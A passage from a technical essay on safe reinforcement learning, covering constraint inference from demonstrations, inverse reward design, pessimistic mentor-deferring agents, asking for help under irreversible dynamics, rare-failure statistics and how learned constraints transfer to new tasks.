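A belief over constraints needs little new theory. If all constraints start out equally plausible, the likelihood that Scobee and Sastry compute already provides one, but their algorithm keeps only the most likely set of constraints. For the driver who always takes the river road, the full belief would show that a ban on the hill road is only 78% probable after ten trips.

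Demonstrations of different quality can reduce uncertainty about the constraints. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask a person to rank groups of demonstrations instead of comparing every pair. The method allows some violations to be worse than others, and it doesn't have to compute a new policy for each constraint it considers. It recovered constraints of varying severity more accurately than earlier methods.

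*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level. The method then returns a constraint that, with that confidence, is at least as strict as the true one. Banning everything would meet this requirement, so the user also sets a minimum performance for the resulting policy. If there are too few demonstrations to meet both requirements, the method reports this and the user can collect more. It would be even more useful to know which demonstrations to collect.

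### A reward is evidence about the places its designer considered

The lawn robot that meets lava has a different uncertainty problem, because its engineer wrote a reward that seems unambiguous. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat that reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, but only in the situations the engineer had in mind.

Let w̃ be the weights in the stated reward and w the weights the engineer really cares about. The robot assumes that engineers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

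P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot encounters, on average, when it follows the stated reward in training. The number β measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. There was no lava in training, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the true weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot's belief about that weight therefore doesn't change.

Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and every ordinary square carries a penalty of 1. A direct route crosses two ordinary squares and two lava squares, while a detour crosses eight ordinary squares.

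| True weight on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −22 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| +10 | 18 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |

A robot that maximises average reward drives through the lava, even though it has represented its uncertainty perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with planning for the worst case, which makes the robot take the detour.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easier version, the robot had a lava detector that had never been triggered. In the harder version, it had no detector and only 50 raw measurements per square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer forgot that lava might exist and fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain. The robot avoided lava in both versions, while a robot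 that took the stated reward literally often drove into it.

In the harder version, nobody had named lava, but the raw measurements still distinguished it from grass. Every method did much worse when the researchers replaced the raw measurements with the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could label lava as a target. So the method can handle a hazard that nobody thought of, provided that the robot's inputs still distinguish it from the known categories.

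The inference also applies to demonstrations. In one of their approximations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues convert the stated reward into β imaginary demonstrations in the training environment and then run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

The drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, because both are new. The results also depend on what the robot compares a path with. If it compares paths with its starting position, great uncertainty makes it stay there. Comparing them with typical behaviour in training worked best, perhaps because the test maps usually allowed a similar path. The true reward also has to be among the candidates, which it probably wouldn't be if the robot described terrain by the colour values of a picture and considered only weighted sums of them.

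Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using this uncertainty well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses the same model to develop a method for querying the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these rewards, treating each as separate evidence. Adding an environment with lava would resolve the uncertainty about lava, but only if the designer thought to include one.

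### Planning for the worst plausible world

Worst-case planning over rewards still assumes that the robot knows how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop that assumption. Their agent considers many world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, and chooses the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. (This β measures pessimism and has nothing to do with the engineer's skill.)

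Suppose the agent has four models and a choice between a known road and a shortcut, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Probability | Known road | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With β = 0.85, the agent considers only A and B and takes the shortcut, which is worth at least 0.8 in both. With β = 0.95, it must also consider C, where the shortcut is disastrous, so it takes the known road.

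An agent like this would never explore, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it samples one world model and one mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, it lets the mentor choose the action. For example, if it samples model A, expects the mentor to earn 0.9 there, and has a worst-case value of 0.4, it defers whenever the random amount is below 0.5. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero, which means it can't rule out disaster no matter what it does.

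The main theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that is simple enough to check, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true world model and c depends on the event. The event can still happen for the first time while the mentor is in charge. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it.

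The proof uses a pessimistic model that makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Experience without E therefore cannot change the ratio of the two models' plausibilities, which is c. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always considers the pessimistic model, so any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers.

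For example, suppose a mentor has driven through puddles but never through water deeper than half a metre. The theorem no longer protects against driving through water in general, because that has a precedent. It still protects against driving through water deeper than half a metre, even though no designer wrote a rule against it.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same point, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1/2, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

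These results need strong assumptions. The true world must be among the agent's models, and the mentor's policy must be among the policies it considers. The models must include all those up to some level of complexity, so that they include the pessimistic variants. The theorem defines an event as a pattern in the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. If a full bottle and an empty one look the same to the agent, harmlessly tipping an empty one once sets a precedent for tipping a full one.

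The guarantee can also require β to be extremely close to 1. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee needs β to be within 10⁻¹¹ of 1. If a long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions raised the agent's belief in the true model to 0.1, β would only have to be within 10⁻⁶ of 1. But nobody can compute the agent's beliefs unless the set of models is very simple, and the results on reward and deferral don't give a time by which they take effect. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, and I think that is right.

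### Errors that nobody can repair

Trial and error works when a learner can recover from its errors. It fails when a learner faces two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, because trying a door reveals which is which only once the learner can't go back. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Many theoretical guarantees avoid it by assuming that every error is reversible or that somebody resets the learner from time to time. Others judge the learner only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up, so a learner stuck behind the wrong door counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues put Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee in this last group.

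An agent that can ask a mentor for help must ask often enough to be safe but rarely enough to be useful. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this tradeoff in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, for an agent that only has to avoid catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm. At each of T steps, every action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe that the agent never observes, but the agent can ask the mentor for the right action in its current situation. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T steps without catastrophe minus the agent's own. The goal is for both the regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

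Their agent also needs some way to use an answer more than once. The paper assumes *local generalisation*: if the agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in situation x′, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a fixed number. With L = 0.01, advice from a situation two units away adds at most two percentage points of risk.

#### Why asking rarely is not always enough

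The paper proves that, even with this assumption, some mentors cannot be followed safely without constantly asking for help. For any agent that asks on a share of steps that falls to zero, there are cases in which its regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. This means that the agent almost certainly does not survive in cases where the mentor certainly would.

The proof divides a line of possible situations into many short sections, each with its own correct action. A wrong action is only slightly dangerous, because a neighbouring section where it may be correct is always nearby. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent faces a million situations spread evenly along the line. It asks 1,000 questions, so it never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections. It has to guess in those, and guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of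 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about one chance in 77,000 of surviving.

No cleverer strategy would help, since the answer in one section says nothing about the answer in the next.

#### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The outlook is much better if the mentor follows a rule from a limited family that the agent knows. Consider a mentor who brakes whenever the gap to the next car is below some distance. One answer gives the agent information about many other gaps, because a mentor who brakes at 20 metres also brakes at 15. The VC dimension measures how flexible such a family is. It is the size of the largest set of situations for which the family's rules can produce every combination of two actions. For the braking rules it is 1, since no such rule brakes at 20 metres but not at 15.

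Plaut and colleagues' 2024 algorithm works for families with a finite VC dimension, as long as the situations are not too concentrated in any narrow range. It also works for arbitrary sequences of situations if the family meets a stricter condition. It has two parts:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate rule and asks the mentor at random moments. After each answer, it reduces the weight of the rules that got it wrong. This limits how many mistakes the agent makes.
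2. Before acting on a rule's suggestion, it looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor gave that same answer. If the nearest one is too far away, it asks. This limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

The second part resembles a safety filter that avoids unfamiliar states, except that the agent gets an answer and can carry on. With situations described by n numbers, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

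regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The regret falls to zero as T grows. The number of questions rises, but more slowly than T, so the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

#### Earning reward as well

An agent may avoid catastrophe but achieve nothing else. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions have permanent effects and nobody resets it, and the 2025 paper proves that it can. There, Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a wrong choice with permanent effects counts against the agent at every later step. They assume that local generalisation also holds for how actions change the state.

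The proof splits the agent's shortfall into two parts: it may choose worse actions than the mentor would in the same state, and it may end up in worse states. A wrong turn costs at most the reward of all the remaining steps. The total shortfall is therefore at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 algorithm asks fewer questions than the 2024 one, at the price of a slightly weaker bound on that regret, T^(−1/(2n+2)). This gives

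shortfall in reward: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The total shortfall and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind for agents with a mentor required a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one.

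The exponents are very close to 1 when n is large. The table shows what the bound on the number of questions would be if all the constants were 1.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. But describing the state of a robot arm with seven joints takes 14 numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint, so the theorem gives no practical assurance for it. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent initial recorded data so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking questions. Demonstrations could supply such data.

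### Choosing what to find out

A learner can also ask fewer questions by choosing more informative ones. The apprentice on the grid can learn whether the errand is possible at all by asking about the corner. Asking about the bottom left square is nearly useless, because the long route doesn't go there.

Qiu and colleagues use a similar idea to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. They represent the learner's belief as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and draw several possible constraints from it. Another demonstration would be informative where these constraints differ.

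If the learner does not know the dynamics either, it has to explore. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study how it should choose where to explore. At every state it visits, their learner sees what the expert would do there and what happens after its own action. It keeps all the cost functions that explain the expert's behaviour and calculates, for each state and action, how far off its estimate could be. This margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits.

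The first of their two algorithms, BEAR, explores wherever the margins are largest. The number of samples it needs is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, divided by the square of the permitted error, so halving the error requires four times as many samples. The second, PCSE, saves effort by considering only policies that might be optimal, since the learner doesn't need to know the exact cost of a state that no sensible policy would visit.

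In four simulated grids, PCSE needed the fewest samples of the six exploration strategies that Yue and colleagues compared. In two of the grids, even a fully trained learner did not recover all the forbidden squares, because some of them did not affect what the expert did. Better exploration can't reveal those squares if the learner can only ask what the expert would do.

Exploration can also be dangerous. PCSE limits the estimated cost of its exploration but lets that cost exceed the expert's limit by a margin that shrinks as the estimates improve. This is suitable in a simulator or when the hazard does little damage. In the two-door example, the learner would have to ask for help before exploring.

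### What the mentor and the agent have to notice

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent can meet them and still be as careless as its mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor is available.

The mentor doesn't have to understand the hazard, though. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster but still never carry it out, because it is too complicated to stumble upon. This is an advantage of asking the mentor "what would you do?" over waiting for them to object. A cook who always takes a pan off the heat after five minutes would give safe answers about the robot with the wax, even without knowing at what temperature wax becomes dangerous. If the same cook were watching on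 an ordinary camera and had been told to step in when the wax got too hot, they might well be too late.

This approach is limited because the theorems assume that the mentor has a sensible action for every state, including states that only the agent would reach. Yue and colleagues leave out states in which every action breaks the constraint, because the expert has no policy there. A mentor who takes over a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from a tree, can't do anything useful either.

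The agent has to notice that it should ask. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists. In their X-ray example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity has to treat them as very different. A person or a training process has to build that distinction into the measure. If the measure ignores what is in the bottle, the agent will tip the bottle without asking. I think this is the most serious weakness of the approach, because an existing measure of similarity is likely to miss a hazard of unknown kind.

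Answers also take time, but the theorems assume they arrive within the same step. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the mentor takes five seconds to answer, the car travels another 100 metres, so it must ask at least 140 metres from the tree or start braking while it waits. Asking therefore works best for machines that can pause safely and for hazards they can detect early.

Finally, the mentor's time costs money. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and asks about 1% of them asks 360 questions an hour. One person could not answer that many carefully, let alone supervise several robots. Grouping decisions into longer manoeuvres would reduce the number of questions, but each answer would have to cover more that could go wrong. The extra cost may be small for a surgical robot that works beside a surgeon anyway, but for a cheap household robot it could exceed the value of the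 work.

Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people do after food poisoning. Their theory does not yet cover this. The approach would again use near-misses as evidence, but they would be the agent's own.

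## Which hazards safe behaviour can reveal

How often a robot has to ask for help depends on how much it can learn from the recordings alone, and the four approaches differ on how much that is. When demonstrators pass up a reward, the robot can infer danger in places where nobody went, but Chou and colleagues proved that it can identify only a small part of a forbidden region this way.

### Only the outer layer

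Chou and colleagues (2018) consider a system that moves at most Δx in one time step. They prove that safe demonstrations can show that a state is forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the forbidden region's edge. This holds for any number of demonstrations, as long as the learner assumes nothing about the region's shape.

For example, a camera robot runs along a straight rail with numbered marks and moves at most one mark per step. Marks 10 to 14 are forbidden, and the camera should get as close as possible to mark 12. An expert who starts from the left stops at mark 9. Going on to mark 10 would have been better, and mark 10 is the only mark on that longer trajectory that the expert did not visit, so it must be forbidden. Going on to mark 11 would have been better still, but the robot would have had to pass through mark 10. The ban on mark 10 is enough to explain why the expert did not do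 this, so mark 11 may be safe or forbidden. An expert who starts from the right stops at mark 15 and reveals in the same way that mark 14 is forbidden. No number of further demonstrations can show whether marks 11, 12 and 13 are safe.

If the robot could move two marks in one step, it could jump from 9 to 11 without touching 10. The learner could then establish that 11 is forbidden and, from the other side, that 13 is too. With shorter steps, the learner can identify a thinner layer of the forbidden region, and in continuous time it can identify only the region's edge.

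The general proof uses the same reasoning. To attribute a violation to a particular state, the learner must know that every other state on the trajectory is safe. The preceding state is therefore safe, and a single step from there can go at most Δx into the forbidden region.

Chou and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that a learner can in principle confirm any safe state, because some safe demonstration could pass through it. With ideal demonstrations, the learner could identify every safe state but could not tell whether the remaining states were forbidden or just unvisited.

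If the learner has identified a hazard's complete outer layer, leaving the interior undecided does no harm, because a robot that cannot jump over the layer cannot get inside. In practice the layer has gaps. Some depend on what the expert is trying to minimise. If the expert minimises distance, no shorter path cuts into a long straight wall at just one point, so the learner cannot establish that the ground along the wall is forbidden. A similar limit left two squares undecided in the five-by-five grid. Other gaps depend on the dynamics. A car that must accelerate as hard as it can to arrive on time has no alternative trajectory, so its driver reveals nothing about the places it passes. Chou and colleagues noted in 2020 that uncertainty about the task cost can only make the gaps larger.

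Assuming a shape for the hazard can let the learner infer what lies inside its outer layer. If the forbidden marks on the rail form one unbroken stretch, then bans on 10 and 14 imply bans on 11, 12 and 13. If there may be two separate stretches, the learner again cannot tell whether the middle marks are forbidden. Even assuming the right shape does not always reveal the whole hazard. In the 2019 experiment with a U-shaped obstacle, the learner could not infer some parts of it.

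Zhang and colleagues' Counterfactual KKT also marks interior states as forbidden. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits what a learner can guarantee but still allows it to guess correctly.

### Four hundred experts for a hundred squares

Kim and colleagues ask when demonstrations determine the exact cost of every action in every state. A ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves has 400 combinations of square and move. Each expert can be represented by how often it uses each combination, which is a point in a 400-dimensional space. The expected cost is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the policies that exactly use up the cost limit lie on a flat surface.

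Two points determine a line in a plane, and three determine a plane in ordinary space. Likewise, it takes 400 independent points to determine a flat surface in 400 dimensions. Kim and colleagues' lemma therefore requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, or 400 for this grid. Each expert must be one that would get more reward if the constraint were removed. No expert may be a mixture of the others, because a mixture adds no new information.

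The lemma also excludes experts on the boundary of the space of possible policies, where at least one of the 400 frequencies is zero. If the experts can choose any policy, the lemma therefore requires each of them to sometimes make every move in every square, including the dangerous ones. An expert could do this under a rule that limits how often something may happen, as with the courier's shortcut, but not under a rule that bans a square outright, since an expert who obeys the ban never goes there.

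The frequencies are also not independent, so the figure of 400 is too high. Apart from the start of a trip and an adjustment for discounting, a walker leaves each square as often as it enters. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes this as one equation per state. The 100 equations leave only 300 frequencies free, so in a discounted problem 300 suitable experts would be enough to locate the surface.

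Even then, the cost of each move would not be unique. If the learner adds an amount to the cost of entering a square and subtracts the same amount from the cost of leaving it, the costs of individual moves change but their total stays the same, again apart from the effects of the start and discounting. Yue and colleagues find the same ambiguity in soft constraints. In their formula, a cost that explains the expert's behaviour is a penalty on better actions that the expert declined, plus an adjustment of this kind.

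Kim and colleagues do not aim for exact recovery, because a learner needs the right costs only in places its tasks give it a reason to visit. This is sensible if future tasks resemble the recorded ones, but it does not protect against a hazard in a place the learner has reason to visit only in a new task.

### When the recordings contain no warning

Recordings are evidence of a hazard only if they would probably have looked different without it. In terms of Bayes' rule,

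odds of a hazard afterwards = odds before × P(recordings | hazard) / P(recordings | no hazard)

If the two probabilities are equal, the odds stay the same, no matter how many recordings there are.

A robot might learn a delivery round from a postal worker in a hill village. An open mine shaft lies behind the hill, where no letters go. Nobody knows that a cellar with a rotten cover lies under the grass beside the post office. In winter the worker crosses a frozen pond, and so far the ice has held. A farmer's dog is sometimes loose in a lane, but the recordings contain only the worker's position. The table shows how the four approaches deal with these hazards.

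| Hazard | Forgone rewards | Demonstrated behaviour only | Failures and near-misses | Asking a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine shaft: no reason to go there | Fails | Copes | Copes after an incident | Copes if the mentor knows |
| Cellar: expert unaware of it | Fails | Copes | Copes after an incident | Depends on the mentor's habits |
| Pond: expert has been lucky | Fails | Fails | Copes if someone records the cracks | Fails if the mentor also crosses |
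| Dog: missing from the features | Fails | Usually fails | Copes if the report mentions the dog | Copes only if the robot asks |

The worker would stay away from the far side of the hill with or without the mine shaft, so the recordings are no evidence of whether the area is safe. Chou and colleagues' method leaves the area undecided. Yue and colleagues' learner in effect permits it, because it treats an action the expert declined as a violation only if that action would have earned more reward, and it rates other declined actions as no less safe than the expert's own. This reflects the field's usual aim, which Liu and colleagues describe as finding the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. A robot that treats the area as permitted is in danger once somebody builds a house behind the hill and it has to deliver letters there. A robot that keeps to demonstrated ground is safe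 from the shaft but never delivers to the new house. Sending the postal worker there first would reveal the shaft, provided the worker knows about it.

The worker's behaviour gives no evidence of the cellar under the grass because the worker does not know it is there. At best, a learner recovers what the expert believes to be dangerous. This can also produce false prohibitions, since a worker who wrongly thinks a bridge is unsafe avoids it just as consistently as one who is right. Keeping to demonstrated ground protects the robot from the cellar, which no person could have warned it about. Lindner and colleagues proved that demonstrations cannot guarantee the safety of anything outside their convex hull, and the cellar shows why staying inside it is sometimes justified. A mentor who is also unaware of the cellar might send the robot across the grass, or might lead it safely around out of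 habit.

The pond is worse, because the recordings make it look safe. Suppose the ice has one chance in 1,000 of breaking on each crossing, and the worker crosses 300 times. The probability of no accident is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, so a clean record only slightly lowers the odds that the pond is dangerous. If people keep only the recordings that end well, a clean record doesn't lower the odds at all. But Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration satisfies every constraint, so their method marks the pond as certainly safe after one crossing. A robot that copies the worker takes the same risk each time, and a hundred robots that each cross 300 times would have about 30 accidents on average. Recording cracks in the ice would give a warning before the first accident.

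When the dog is loose, the worker takes a longer way round, but the recordings do not show why. On other days the worker walks down the lane, so the learner marks it as safe. The detours imply that part of the lane is forbidden, and no map can satisfy both conditions. This contradiction is useful because it may mean that a feature is missing from the recordings, although a worker who sometimes takes needless detours could also cause it.

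Common ways of handling such contradictions hide this clue. When a new demonstration crosses ground the learner had marked as forbidden, Chou and colleagues' 2018 method drops the better-scoring trajectory that led to the ban. This removes false prohibitions, but it would also erase the evidence of the dog, so a designer should inspect such trajectories before discarding them.

Copying the worker exactly would normally protect the robot even from hazards that nobody recorded. It fails here because the worker looks for the dog before choosing a route, and the robot cannot copy that decision if it cannot detect the dog. A mentor standing in the lane could give the right answer, but the robot has little reason to ask because it has seen many safe trips down the lane.

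### Counting runs without a failure

Statistics cannot identify a hidden hazard, but it can limit how often hazards of all kinds cause failures. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

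A failure rate above 1% would make 300 clean runs unlikely. For large n, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n clean runs is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million clean runs.

This bound covers the mine shaft, the cellar, the pond and the dog without anyone listing them, as long as somebody would notice a failure. But it applies only to whoever made the runs. After 300 days without an accident, the postal worker's accident rate is probably below 1% a day, and the true rate on the ice, one in 1,000, is well below that. The same record gives no bound for a robot that takes different routes. The robot needs its own accident-free runs, and they have to be independent, which 300 trips on one cold morning would not be, because they all test the same ice.

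### Estimating how many kinds are still missing

Once incidents have happened, people can estimate how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. The method is the Good–Turing estimate. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces it to work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The estimate is

P(next incident is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

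where N is the number of recorded incidents and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. If 30 of 1,000 incidents are the only ones of their kind, about 3% of future incidents will be of kinds not yet on record.

This follows from comparing each incident in the record with the other 999. Exactly 30 incidents have no other of the same kind. If the incidents are independent and come from the same source, the next one should be of a new kind at about the same rate, 30 in 1,000.

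Software testers use this method too. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, which means automatically running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each path through the program counts as a kind. In one example, after twelve hours of testing, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. The paper uses this figure as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a security flaw.

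The estimate is unreliable for small samples. If there have been five incidents, three of one kind and two of another, N₁ is zero, so the estimated chance of a new kind is zero. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) describes a similar risk for a clustering algorithm that is run repeatedly from different starting points, where a stopping rule based only on this estimate could end the search too early.

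The estimate also depends on how finely people classify the incidents. It is again zero if they file everything under "collision", because no kind occurs only once, and 100% if they describe each incident in so much detail that every one is unique. A useful scheme groups incidents that the same precaution would prevent, which requires some understanding of their causes.

The estimate also doesn't show how serious the new kinds of incident will be. It gives only their share of all incidents, so how often they occur depends on the failure rate too. If a robot has an incident once in 10,000 runs and 3% of incidents are of new kinds, it meets a new kind about once in 333,000 runs. A large fleet could meet one every week, and a single one could do more damage than all the other incidents together.

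### What a new deployment changes

Both calculations assume that future conditions are like past ones. The bound requires the same failure probability on every run, and the Good–Turing estimate requires incidents to come from the same distribution. Moving a robot to another town or changing the season, task or software can break both assumptions.

Suppose a delivery robot completes 300 clean runs in a town without trams and then moves to a city where it meets a tram on 5% of its runs. The clean record contains no evidence about those runs, so in the worst case all of them fail. Even if the other 95% are like the runs in the first town, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to

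0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

Similarly, if 3% of incidents in the first town were of new kinds, the share in the city could be far higher, because the city has trams and the town's incidents, however many there were, could not have involved one.

This calculation is possible only because someone knows about the trams and how often the robot will meet them. If nobody knows what has changed, the old record gives no bound, and the robot has to build a new record. If it fails on 1% of runs in the city, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next 300 runs. That may be acceptable if a failure means a late parcel, but not if it could kill someone.

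## Whether a learned constraint survives a new task or new dynamics

A delivery robot that moves to another town has to start a new record of clean runs, but whether it must also relearn its constraints depends on what has changed. Its task may be new, such as a different set of addresses. Its dynamics may change because of rain or a heavier load. Familiar hazards may turn up in new places, as when roadworks move to another street. The town may also contain a kind of hazard that appears in none of the recordings, such as trams. The evidence that constraints carry over is strongest for new tasks and almost absent for new kinds of hazard.

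### A new task

A correct constraint still holds if only the reward changes. In tests, Lindner and colleagues' learner stayed safe when the goals moved, and Kim and colleagues removed most false walls by training on several tasks at once. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) separates the constraint from the task reward so that a robot can reuse it, and demonstrates this on tray-carrying and wall-following tasks.

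Researchers disagree about whether the learner needs a constraint at all, or whether a penalty would do. Hugessen and colleagues, who reduce Kim and colleagues' game to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, fold the weight λ into the cost c, so the game becomes

max over c, min over π: J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

Kim and colleagues' convergence guarantee requires a bounded set of costs, so it no longer holds under the simplification. Hugessen and colleagues reply that the guarantee often doesn't apply to large neural networks anyway.

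The simpler method was tested on five simulated robots, with five training runs each. Its basic version broke the constraints less often than Anwar and colleagues' method. An improved version also earned more reward before the first violation, mainly because it penalised any cost that the learner assigned to states the expert had visited. The results varied widely between runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference. Every robot was tested on the task it had trained on.

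Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches on new tasks as well. They call the learned penalty a reward correction. For S states, A actions and a permitted error ε, the number of samples that guarantees success is, apart from other factors, proportional to

reward correction: SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

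explicit constraint: SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

The second figure is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 when γ is 0.7 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The extra samples go into estimating which actions would have earned more than the expert's, because the constraint must forbid those actions. Both figures are upper bounds, so an explicit constraint may not always take longer to learn, though it did in the experiments.

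The correction can fail on a new task. In the earlier example, the penalty of 1.5 on the short route no longer kept the learner off it once the long route got worse. Yue and colleagues prove more generally that the correction fails if the change makes an unsafe action more attractive by more than the margin the correction had left.

A hard constraint does not have this weakness. Yue and colleagues prove that it keeps the agent away from every action that is forbidden in both the old and the new environment. The cost limit is zero, so any positive cost violates the constraint, however large the reward.

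One experiment compared a reward correction with an explicit constraint on four seven-by-seven grids. In the new versions of the grids, the share of moves that went in a random direction rose from 5% to 10%, and the value of the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 or 15. The reward correction was quicker to learn but led to violations in the new grids. With the explicit constraint, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's. Another test allowed a small amount of constraint cost and raised the value of the goal in steps of 0.2. The reward correction became unsafe at 1.6, while the explicit constraint was still safe at 2.

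The correction also failed on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, where the only changes were 10% larger rewards and some noise in the robot's measurements.

Hugessen and colleagues recommend using the learned function differently on a new task, so these results do not refute their proposal. They would turn the function back into a cost with a limit and fit a new weight, whereas Yue and colleagues added the correction to the new reward without rescaling it. In the two-route example, the penalty of 1.5 would become a cost of 1.5 with a limit of zero, which rules out the short route however much reward it earns.

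Neither paper tests this remedy in Yue and colleagues' new grids. It might work less well there than in the example, because a learned penalty can also assign small costs to harmless states. Those costs hardly matter as penalties, but a limit of zero would forbid the states entirely. Peng and Billard found a similar problem when their robot incurred costs on safe steps.

A penalty seems good enough for imitating an expert on one known task, at least when the rule is a simple ban. On a new task, the robot needs to treat the cost as a limit, even if it learned that cost as a penalty. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also argues that learners must represent safety explicitly for their rewards to transfer efficiently.

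### When an explicit cost also fails

An explicit cost can still fail when the dynamics change. Yue and colleagues give an example with a soft constraint, simplified here by leaving out discounting. Entering a certain square costs 1 and the limit is 0.8, so the expert avoids the square. A learned cost of 0.85 explains this equally well. Suppose the ground changes and the path leads into the square only 90% of the time. The true expected cost is 0.9, which is still over the limit, but the learner calculates 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, which is below the limit, and takes the path.

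Yue and colleagues also bound how much performance a learned hard constraint can lose under new dynamics. The loss is small if the two sets of dynamics are similar and the learned cost is accurate. The bound assumes that the true constraint stays the same and that every safe state is visited sometimes. It is also very loose. One factor in it is about 3.2 million for a seven-by-seven grid with eight moves and γ = 0.7.

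Hard constraints avoid the problem with the 0.85, because any chance of incurring a positive cost violates a limit of zero. But the states a learner should forbid can still depend on the dynamics.

### Dry brakes and wet brakes

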